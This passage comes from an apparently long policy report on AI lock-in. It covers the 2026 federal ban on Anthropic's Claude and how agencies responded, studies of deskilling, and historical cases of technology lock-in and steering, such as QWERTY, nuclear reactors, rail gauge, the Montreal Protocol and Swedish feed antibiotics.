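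Leaving Claude was harder for people who had built on it. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, told NOTUS that the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts" (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*). The Pentagon had the most to rebuild. Claude was the first AI model it had approved for classified networks, and Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform, depended on prompts and automated steps built with Anthropic's coding tool. One contractor's chief executive told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). Some Pentagon staff put off the change because they were still building on Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle.

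Staff also had to learn which mistakes to expect from a new model. Installing a different model takes minutes, according to a source close to Palantir quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, though security reviews take far longer. But each model makes different mistakes, and people learn them by trial and error. An analyst who had learned to double-check Claude's dates, for example, might not know that the new model gets dates right but mixes up names. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-trust machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened.

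### One government, two outcomes

The civilian ban lasted about five weeks. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked it with an injunction that took effect on April 2. GSA (2026) put Anthropic back on its platform and its schedule the next day, citing the injunction. HHS employees could log in again and found their earlier conversations intact, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'* (2026).

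On August 27 Lin ruled that the ban was unlawful because the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it proper notice (Alder, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). She also struck down one of Hegseth's two designations, which he had made under separate laws. Anthropic had to challenge the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused to suspend it in April and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. The court accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse expects it to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

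So the civilian agencies were free to return to Claude and the Pentagon kept removing it, which makes for a useful comparison.

The Pentagon mostly stopped using Claude. On September 10, two weeks after the six months were up, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

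Both men had reasons to call the move a success. Michael had led the failed talks with Anthropic, and Sankar's company had to do much of the replacing. Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much more than Claude. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. But that official mostly blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents or connect the tool to email, rather than the model itself. The department's exit was also incomplete, since news reports during the dispute said that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

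Civilian agencies still sought Claude. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders for it in May and again in July, and the Energy Department's top IT official said that "everybody wants" it, according to *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026).

On October 19 HHS announced that it intended to give Anthropic a contract without competition, to keep Claude running until it could hold a full competition among suppliers. It argued in its notice that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarizing. These are ordinary chatbot tasks, and in March HHS had told its staff to do them with other tools. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said the notice looked like an admission of dependence (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*).

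The notice's wording is weak evidence for Tillipman's view, though it may be right. Officials who want to skip a competition usually have to argue that only one supplier will do, so they have a reason to say so even if it isn't true. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had begun moving its own chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini after the ban. The notice does show that in October HHS would rather defend an awkward contract than make its staff switch again for a few months.

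Anthropic's introductory discount, one of the $1 offers of 2025, was due to expire on October 31. On October 27, GSA announced a new 40% discount with no minimum purchase, so agencies pay for what they use, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). State, local, tribal and territorial governments are also eligible.

Anthropic's own announcement of the discount, *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), reports that about 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude, that weekly users of its government version have risen about eightfold since February, and that use in federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. Anthropic gives no starting numbers, so the eightfold rise could be from 1,000 users to 8,000 or from 50,000 to 400,000. The 500 also include state and local bodies, which Trump's order never covered.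 Still, if the figures are roughly right, the ban didn't reduce civilian use for long.

### Did the courts bring Claude back?

Eight months after the president ordered agencies to drop Claude, they were using more of it than before. The simpler reading is that a judge blocked the order and agencies went back to what they had been doing, though someone who fears lock-in could see a failed attempt to leave.

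For April, the simpler reading is clearly right. GSA gave the injunction as its reason, access came back within days of the injunction taking effect, and the government told the court on April 6 that it had withdrawn its guidance against Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic blacklisting blocked for now* (2026). Five weeks was also too short for most agencies to find out whether they could manage without Claude. HHS was still planning while access was off, and its chief AI office told divisions to work out what depended on Claude and to change nothing yet.

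The rulings explain less of what came later. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), Lin wrote that she was restoring the earlier state of affairs, and that the Pentagon remained free to move to other suppliers if it did so lawfully. Her order did not require the Federal Communications Commission to buy Claude in May or HHS to seek a no-bid contract in October. The agencies chose to do so, probably because of some mix of quality, price and the effort of switching. Nobody has published data that would separate the three.

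The Pentagon's exit is the best evidence against strong lock-in. It had built more on Claude than anyone else and its staff were slow to comply, but it still stopped using Claude in a little over seven months because the order stayed in force there. A determined organization could leave one supplier, though doing so took time and some work was lost.

### Changing supplier and giving up AI

None of the big departments that dropped Claude went back to working without AI. Suppose 80 people in an office of 100 use Claude, and an order forbids it. If 75 of them move to ChatGPT and five go back to doing the work by hand, Claude use falls to zero but AI use falls only to 75. Trump's order applied only to Claude, and officials were pushing staff to use more AI at the same time. One military official told Vincent about a new rule that staff had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before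 bringing it in.

The episode is fairly good evidence for the third view, that someone does decide, about which supplier officials use. It offers very little evidence about whether an office can stop using AI, except for a detail in the Air Force Times article. A Pentagon official said that staff were now doing some of Claude's tasks, such as searching large sets of data, by hand in programs like Microsoft Excel. They could do that because they already knew how. Most federal workers had used Claude for months or perhaps a year, and had learned their jobs before it arrived. Stopping would be harder for an office that has used AI for ten years and hired half its staff in that time.

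### Losing the skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), the study people cite most often here, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had just introduced an AI tool. The tool marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the patient's bowel. After it arrived, the doctors used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

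A drop of six patients in every hundred is large, and it happened quickly. The most obvious explanation is that doctors who get used to the marks look less carefully without them, but the doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, and other things changed too. Including the AI examinations, the number of patients in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier. The examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved before they had the tool. A loss of skill alone doesn't easily explain that, because randomized trials have generally found that such tools raise detection. Some of the drop may be due to the pace of work or a different mix of patients.

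Experiments give cleaner evidence about people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students who had only their books and notes. On the exam, which they took without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A second version of the chatbot gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers. Its users did 127% better in practice and almost no worse on the exam.

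Adults at work show something similar. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know, some with an AI assistant and some without. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who asked it to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. Anthropic, which did the research, sells such assistants and had little to gain from the result.

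Neither experiment involved people forgetting something they knew. They suggest that the bigger danger for an office may be that staff hired after the tool arrives never learn the work. A benefits clerk with 15 years of cases behind her might be rusty after a few years with a chatbot, but a clerk who started last spring may never have learned how to treat seasonal earnings. The newer clerk's problem takes longer to appear, and practice can't bring back a skill she never had. The results with hints in the Turkish trial and with explanations in Shen and Tamkin's also suggest that much depends on how the tool works and how people use it, and an office can change both without giving up AI.

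### Bodies that went back to people

A few organizations have partly reversed their adoption of AI. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 call-center jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff union objected that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologized and let the workers keep their jobs.

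Klarna kept its assistant, so it changed its mix of AI and human work rather than withdrawing the AI. Both companies also reversed course early, while experienced workers were still on staff or easy to hire. Kahn's prepaid train tickets were supposed to keep an alternative available in this way, but an employer who waits ten years may find that nobody has paid to keep those workers available.

The Small Business Administration's long pause on almost all its AI is probably the nearest thing to a full withdrawal in government. The agency kept operating, but GAO's auditors recorded only the pause itself, and not how long staff took to do their work without AI or how many mistakes they made. As a result, one of the few natural experiments on whether adoption can be undone has gone almost unused.

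### Switching it off on purpose

Hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail. A state benefits agency could similarly rehearse working without AI and measure how well its caseworkers do. It could give them a test of hard questions, like the one in Los Angeles, before they get a chatbot. Two years later, it could switch the chatbot off for eight weeks in a randomly chosen half of its offices and give the test again in the first and last weeks.

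If the experienced caseworkers scored 49% before the chatbot, 41% in the first week without it and 48% in the eighth, their skill would have faded but come back with practice, and the agency could leave AI after a couple of bad months. If caseworkers hired since the chatbot arrived scored 30% in the first week and 33% in the eighth, the agency would have to train them almost from scratch, and each year's hiring would make leaving harder. The agency should also count how many cases each office closes, because accurate decisions don't help an applicant who is still waiting for food aid after three months. If the offices without AI fell far behind with the same number of staff, they would need bigger budgets to give up the tool, however much their caseworkers remembered.

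## Earlier technologies: did unplanned uptake lock users in?

Most federal staff had used Claude for a year or less when the order to drop it came, so the episode can't show how hard it is to leave a tool after decades of use. Some older technologies have been in use that long. Typists have used nearly the same keyboard layout since the 1870s, and one family of reactor designs dominates the world's nuclear power stations. Economists have cited both as cases where an early lead left people stuck with a technology worse than an alternative. In American courts, by contrast, risk scores spread widely, but many judges then ignored them.

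### How an early lead can settle the outcome

A technology has *increasing returns* if it becomes more worth adopting as more people adopt it. A track gauge is more useful to a railway if neighboring railways use it too, and aircraft designs improve as airlines gain experience with them. The economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models what happens when many people choose separately between two such technologies.

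In an example of the model with invented numbers, half of the adopters value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, choose the technology worth more to them at that moment, and keep it.

At first everyone takes their favorite, so the lead goes up or down at random, as if by coin toss. When A is four ahead, its lead is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2, which cancels a B lover's preference. When A is five ahead, the lead is worth 2.5, and B lovers take A as well. Everyone after that chooses A, because its lead only grows. B could equally have won by getting five ahead first. On average, it takes 25 adopters for one technology to get five ahead, so in a market of a million people, the order of the first few dozen arrivals usually determines what everyone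 else uses.

A small push at the start matters a lot. If someone buys three copies of A before the market opens, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%.

With these numbers neither result is better, since half the people get their second choice whichever technology wins. But suppose B improved by 1 for each adopter, twice as fast as A. If the first five people all prefer A, which has a 1 in 32 chance, A is worth 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 to the next B lover and B is worth only 10, so everyone takes A from then on. After 100 adopters, A is worth 60 to an A lover, who would have gotten 108 from B if those 100 people had chosen it instead. But nobody wants to be the first to take B, because that person would get only 8 or 10 from the rough early version, and the people who benefited later wouldn't compensate them.

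Small subsidies stop working soon after the market tips. When A leads by five, a B lover prefers A by only 0.5, and a subsidy of 0.6 for B would win them back. When A leads by 100, the B lover prefers A by 48. A subsidy of 53 would win everybody over to B, but it would eventually drive A out if it stayed in place. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur calls this a razor's edge for governments that want to keep two technologies alive.

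The result depends on how returns change with adoption. If each adopter lowered a technology's value, as happens when dam builders use up the best rivers, people would move to whichever technology was behind and the market would split about evenly. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from extra adopters level off. In the model, nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut prices or pay people to switch, as real companies do.

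### One person in a hundred

Arthur's adopters differ only in which technology they like. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) considered people who differ in their threshold, the number of others they need to see doing something before they will do it too. One judge in the Northwestern survey, who forbids generative AI until other federal judges have finished testing it, has such a threshold.

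Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody joins the first rioter and the riot ends there. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

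The jump also occurs when thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25. When the distribution was narrow, about six people rioted. When its standard deviation passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, because there were then just enough people with low thresholds to keep the chain going.

He meant the model to cover new technologies as well, and gave the example of Korean villages where women waited to see whether others used birth control. Applied to courts, the model implies that a courthouse where every judge uses AI could have nearly the same mix of judges as one where hardly any do, so the first would not necessarily be full of enthusiasts.

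A full cascade can happen without lock-in. Suppose that people in the first crowd also stop when too few others are taking part, and that the person with threshold 0 goes home for good. The person with threshold 99 now sees only 98 others and leaves, then the person with threshold 98 leaves, and so on until the riot ends. Adoption that rests only on other people's example can collapse as quickly as it grew. Lock-in requires something else that makes leaving hard.

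### The keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, built a typewriter whose metal arms jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. He rearranged the letters to reduce the jams, and Remington began making the machine in 1873 with a layout very close to today's QWERTY. David (1985) estimates in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the United States had not much more than 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers had other layouts, including one with the letters DHIATENSOR in the easiest row to reach, which can spell over 70% of English words. But by about 1905 the main rivals were offering QWERTY too.

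David, an economic historian, thinks QWERTY was locked in because typewriters had become part of a larger system that was "nobody's design". Typists learned to touch-type, at first on Remingtons. He names three features that together caused lock-in. A machine was useful only with someone trained on its layout (*technical interrelatedness*). As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists learned QWERTY, which made those machines cheaper to staff (*economies of scale*). And a typist couldn't easily unlearn a layout (*quasi-irreversibility*). Manufacturers could change the keys at little cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

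David based his claim that the market had settled on the wrong layout partly on a US Navy experiment from the 1940s, which found that retraining typists on a layout patented by August Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, describes the search for the Navy report. Several major libraries couldn't find it, and it eventually turned up in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse that was the headquarters of a group promoting Dvorak's keyboard.

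The Navy had given 14 typists about 83 hours of training on the Dvorak keyboard, and their average speed rose 75%, from 32 words a minute to 56. Another 18 typists got more training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the report used the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and averages of the first four and last four for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later investigator reported that he had run the experiment.

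In 1956 the General Services Administration published a more careful test. Ten government typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed. They then kept practicing alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill. The QWERTY typists improved faster, and the government stayed with QWERTY.

Twenty typists are too few to rule out a modest advantage for Dvorak. In West (1998), *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, eight experienced QWERTY typists typed common pairs of letters on both keyboards and were 4.0% faster on Dvorak. If that carried over to ordinary text, someone who types four hours a day would save about nine minutes daily and need about 650 working days to make up for 100 hours of retraining. Someone who types one hour a day would need more than ten years. Staying with QWERTY may therefore be sensible for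 a trained typist even if Dvorak is slightly better. A child learning to type would lose nothing by starting on Dvorak, but would then find QWERTY on almost every other keyboard.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, conclude that QWERTY was neither an accident nor inferior for its time. They show that, inside the machine, Sholes put the metal arms for letters that rarely appear together in English next to each other. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words, would have made neighboring arms strike in succession only 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout.

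Their finding rules out the idea that luck picked a bad layout, but it doesn't rule out lock-in. Arthur notes in his 1983 paper that real cases most often begin with a technology that suits the conditions of the day, but the conditions then change and people can't easily adapt. Computers, unlike typewriters, have no metal arms to jam. Galbraith and Kay point out that users can now rearrange their keys with free software and hardly ever do, which they take as evidence that history isn't holding users to the old layout. But the price of the keyboard was never the main obstacle, and free software doesn't shorten the 100 hours of practice.

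Laboratory evidence also favors the skeptics. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experiments to see whether buyers would stay with a worse product and found no such cases, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). They concluded that lock-in to a worse product is more a concern of theorists than a problem in real markets. But buyers in a laboratory haven't spent years learning to use one of the products, which is what David thought mattered. The keyboard is probably a case of lock-in in which people lose very little.

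### Reactors built for submarines

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other reactors use gas, or water containing a heavier form of hydrogen. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. But light-water reactors took most of the world market.

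Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines. When utilities began to buy reactors, light water had a large head start, and other designs were not ready in time to catch up. In Arthur's model, the Navy would be the buyer who took the first few copies of A for its own reasons.

The Navy chose how to power its submarines, and nobody there was responsible for choosing a reactor for the world's power stations. But the utilities' choices weren't very independent. Federal policy directed the development of commercial reactors and gave utilities incentives to invest in them, according to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). Soon after the war, the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about a fifth of federal research spending. A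 law also limited what companies would have to pay after an accident. This subsidy is hard to value, but by 2005 it was worth at least as much as everything the commission spent on civilian power reactor research between 1954 and 1972.

Nuclear power is therefore weaker evidence about uncoordinated adoption than its place in the economics literature suggests, because a few public bodies shaped the options before the utilities chose among them. It is good evidence for the narrower claim that a body can settle a question for a whole industry while making a much smaller decision for itself.

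It is also hard to say whether the world ended up with the wrong reactor. Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior, but that judgment compares a design with decades of experience behind it to designs with much less. Under increasing returns, nobody can know how good the losing technology would have become. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that reliance on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. If so, it is a serious problem for people who see scattered adoption as a safeguard, since everyone noticed the failures and the industry still couldn't change course. A utility can't swap the reactor in a light-water plant for another kind, and if it wants a new plant, most of the experienced builders and engineers work on light water.

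### Scores that judges ignored

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. Many courts now give the judge a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Virginia tried such a tool in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002, and Kentucky, which had used some form of scoring since the 1970s, made it a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Both states hoped to reduce the number of people in jail. In other states, counties often chose whether to use such a tool.

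In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky. The 2011 law substantially changed how judges set bail, but it led to only a small increase in the number of defendants released. Missed court dates and crime before trial both rose. The changes eroded as judges returned to their earlier habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without a cash payment rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. The tool remained mandatory throughout, so judges kept receiving scores but gave them less weight.

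Judges have resisted other risk tools. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which studies one such case, argues that many researchers assume without evidence that officials rely on predictions uncritically.

Courts still use the scores. In September 2024, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, described their adoption as widespread, but found that the way courts had introduced them had limited what they achieved. In Kentucky, the debate has shifted to the judges. Kentucky Law Journal's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* suggests training judges regularly because they may be introducing bias when they override the scores.

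Judges never became locked in because little besides the law kept them using the scores. A score is no more useful to a judge when judges in the next county use it too. Judges also kept making the bail decision themselves, so they could still decide the way they used to, and ignoring a score takes no extra time.

| | Keyboard layout | Light-water reactors | Pretrial risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
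| Who chose | Manufacturers, employers and typists, separately | The US Navy for submarines, then utilities under federal policy | Legislatures and courts, one place at a time |
| What tied adopters together | Typists' training and the stock of matching machines | Shared experience and a head start paid for by the government | Very little beyond the law |
| Worse than the alternative? | Probably not, or by a few percent | Perhaps, but nobody developed the alternatives as far | Little different from judges deciding without scores |
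| Could adopters leave? | Yes, after about 100 hours of practice each | Hardly, because plants are expensive and last for decades | Yes, and many judges did so in practice |

### What ties AI users together

David's three features let us compare AI tools with the keyboard, but the answer depends on whether we are asking about leaving one supplier or giving up AI altogether.

The ties to a particular supplier look weaker than the typist's. Staff type ordinary English into every chatbot, so most of what they learn on one is useful on the next. The prompts, automated steps and connections that an organization builds around one model are harder to transfer, and they made the Pentagon's departure from Claude slow but not impossible. A supplier with more customers can also spend more on improving its model, which is a form of increasing returns. But an early lead settles the outcome only if rivals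 can't match it, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that competitors have caught up with leading models within months.

The Navy's part in the reactor story has a closer parallel in federal agencies' acceptance of the $1 chatbot offers of 2025. Each agency was thinking of its own staff, but the offers may have given a few companies the kind of head start that raises A's chances from 50% to 80%. An agency can let a chatbot contract expire, though, while a utility expects to run a reactor for decades.

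Whether AI locks users in depends on whether one office's adoption makes AI more worthwhile for the next, which differs between institutions. Among the 100 invented newsrooms, each adopter reduces the gain to the others, so Arthur's model would predict a divided market and no lock-in. The 21 newspapers aren't locked in either, although adoption leaves all of them worse off. They would need a permanent rule to stay off AI, because each would go back to it as soon as the rule ended. Users who are locked in need only a temporary push, because once most have switched, nobody has a reason to switch back.

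Increasing returns are most likely in courts, because longer AI-written filings would make AI tools more useful to the judges and opposing lawyers who have to deal with them. The survey of federal judges shows only slight signs of this so far.

Typists stayed with the keyboard because they had learned to use it, whereas people may stay with AI because they have lost the skills to work without it or never acquired them. Kentucky's judges could return to their old habits because they still had them, which may not be true of a caseworker hired after the chatbot arrived. The judges also gave up nothing by returning, but a clerk who stops using a chatbot to draft letters has to find the time to write them. Kentucky is therefore a fair guide to what may happen when an agency orders its staff to consult an AI's advice, but a poor guide to whether staff will stop using a tool that does the work for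 them.

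## Earlier technologies that were steered after wide use

Locked-in adopters need only a temporary push to switch, and railroads in the American South organized their own in 1886. On May 31 and June 1, their workers moved one rail three inches inward along about 13,000 miles of track so that trains from the rest of the country could run on it.

The South's track was wider because the chief engineers on the early railroads each chose a gauge (the distance between the rails) for their own line, with little thought that the lines would one day connect. By the early 1880s most US railroads used the standard gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, but about three quarters of southern track was 5 feet wide. At the border, workers lifted each freight car with a steam hoist and put different wheels under it. The mismatched car then had to travel slowly and could tip over on curves. One southern railroad spent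 $33,355 on these transfers in 1885, equal to 21% of its net income.

*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) models why companies that were losing money in this way might still not convert their track. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one railroad runs from the border to a midway town and a second runs from there to a larger city. Each would pay 10 to convert. If only the first converts, it saves 6 on freight for its own towns, because freight for the city still has to change wheels at the midway town. If only the second converts, freight for the city has to change wheels twice. If both convert, each saves 15. Both would gain by converting together, but neither will convert first.

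The southern railroads could convert together because most of them already belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which had been fixing freight prices and dividing up traffic since 1875. Members agreed to convert at their annual convention in July 1885 and settled the details the following February. Gross argues that the cartel also made the conversion profitable, because if the railroads had competed on price, the savings would have gone to their customers and the railroads couldn't have recovered the cost.

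Gross used the cartel's records of freight on 52 routes from northern ports. On the shortest quarter of the routes, rail's share rose from 40% to 56%, at the expense of steamships. On the longest quarter, where changing wheels had been a smaller part of the cost, rail's share didn't rise. Total freight grew no faster on the short routes than on the long ones, and prices didn't change apart from a few small increases. Steamship companies belonged to the cartel too, and they had little reason to vote for lower prices after losing traffic. By the end of June, shares in the region's largest railroad had gained 17 percentage points more than the market's movements would predict.

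Customers who switched from ship to rail at the same price presumably got better service, but the railroads seem to have kept most of the gain. The records end in 1890, so cheaper or more plentiful freight may have come later. Two lines outside the cartel had converted by themselves in 1881 and 1885, and Gross accepts that the others might eventually have followed. Still, the case shows that adopters who have a way to agree can redirect a technology themselves, though they may do so mostly for their own benefit. Congress outlawed such cartels in 1890, so newspapers that agreed today on how much AI to use might face questions from a competition regulator.

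### Millions of users and a few factories

Refrigerators, spray cans and foam cushions once relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that neither burn nor poison people. High in the atmosphere, CFCs break down ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of this in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. A household could do almost nothing to protect itself by giving up spray cans, because the damage depended on everyone's emissions.

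Governments regulated production rather than households. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required each country to limit the CFCs it made and consumed. Developed countries originally had to cut CFCs by 20% from 1986 levels by 1994 and by 50% by 1998, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. Only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included all the major producers, according to Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

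The Montreal Protocol defines a country's consumption of CFCs as production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it without counting refrigerators. A country that makes 100 units, imports 10 and exports 30 has consumed 80. From 1993, countries could no longer deduct exports to countries outside the treaty. If all 30 units went to such countries, the exporter's consumption would count as 110, and it might break its limit without using any more gas at home. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing both suppliers and customers. Duncan Brack, who studied these trade rules, concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting signatories and limiting damage to the ozone layer. Developing countries got more time to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

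Good substitutes were not widely available in 1987. Manufacturers had disputed the science for years, until a worldwide ban looked likely, and the largest later profited from selling the replacements. So a rule can come before good substitutes are widely available if producers expect to profit from supplying them. The treaty was slower to phase out methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill soil pests, because some growers said they had no adequate alternative and won exemptions for years after the deadline.

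The first replacements, HCFCs, still damaged the ozone layer, though less, so governments had to phase them out too. The next, HFCs, do not damage it but warm the climate. When governments considered limiting HFCs in 2015, some worried that a few companies' patents would keep others from making the alternatives, according to C2ES's *Technological Change in the Production Sector under the Montreal Protocol* (2015).

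The treaty is among the most successful attempts to steer a technology after wide use. Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it bans, and a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. Some producers have cheated. In 2018 scientists measuring the air reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although all legal production should have ended in 2010. Countries' own reports had missed the increase. Scientists later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again. *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025), from the environmental campaign group EIA, describes the weaknesses in the treaty's institutions that the episode exposed.

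### Antibiotics in animal feed

From the 1950s, farmers added small doses of antibiotics to feed because the animals grew faster. Each farmer got the extra meat, but the doses also killed susceptible bacteria and left resistant ones to multiply. Those could spread to other farms and to people, so the harm was shared, much as it was among the 21 newspapers. In 1969 a British government committee under Michael Swann recommended that drugs important in human medicine not be used to promote growth. European rules followed in 1970, but they included no way to withdraw a growth promoter if doctors later began to use a related drug.

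In 1986, Sweden became the first country to ban all antibiotic growth promoters. Its farmers had asked for the ban. Like Schelling's hockey player, they wanted a rule that bound everyone. Sven-Erik Johansson, a pig farmer near Västerås, told the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (*Four decades without antibiotics in animal feed*) that he had already stopped using the drugs, although feed without them cost more. He argued for a ban at local farmers' meetings, and most members of the national federation eventually backed one, though some larger pig producers voted against it. The ban's supporters were probably not acting only on principle. *The Swedish experience* (Grundin, Blanco-Penedo and colleagues, 2020) recounts that news reports about drugs for healthy animals had damaged farming's image, which the federation was trying to repair.

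Fattening pigs, cattle and turkeys did well without the drugs, but piglets did not. Nordeus (2019) reports that piglet deaths rose by 1.5% and that survivors took five or six days longer to reach 25 kilograms. Veterinarians prescribed more antibiotics to treat the diarrhea that piglets get after weaning.

| Year | Antibiotics sold for animals in Sweden (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 53.4 |
| 1986 | 29.5 |
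| 1988–1993 | about 35 a year |
| 1995 | 25.4 |
| 2025 | 9.1 |

Growth promoters made up 36% of the 1984 total, so about 34 tonnes went to treatment that year. Total annual sales were about the same between 1988 and 1993, when farmers could get antibiotics only on a veterinarian's prescription, which suggests that the ban removed growth promoters but barely changed sales for treatment. Wierup, Wahlström and Bengtsson (2021), in *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals*, attribute the larger fall that came later mainly to long-term work to prevent disease, through cleaner barns, controls on imported animals and regular visits by veterinarians. Sales per kilogram of livestock, which adjusts for changes in the number of animals, were about 70% lower in 2025 than in the early 1980s, according to the Public Health Agency of Sweden's *Sales of antibiotics in animals*.

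Piglet diarrhea remains the main difficulty. From 1992 Swedish farmers controlled it with high doses of zinc oxide in feed, until those products came off the market in 2022. Sales of one group of antibiotics for piglets then rose. Gut bacteria became more resistant to neomycin, a member of that group, and veterinarians have had to start using another drug, apramycin. After each restriction, farmers turned to another treatment that brought its own problems, but total antibiotic use stayed far below its original level.

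#### Denmark's prescriptions

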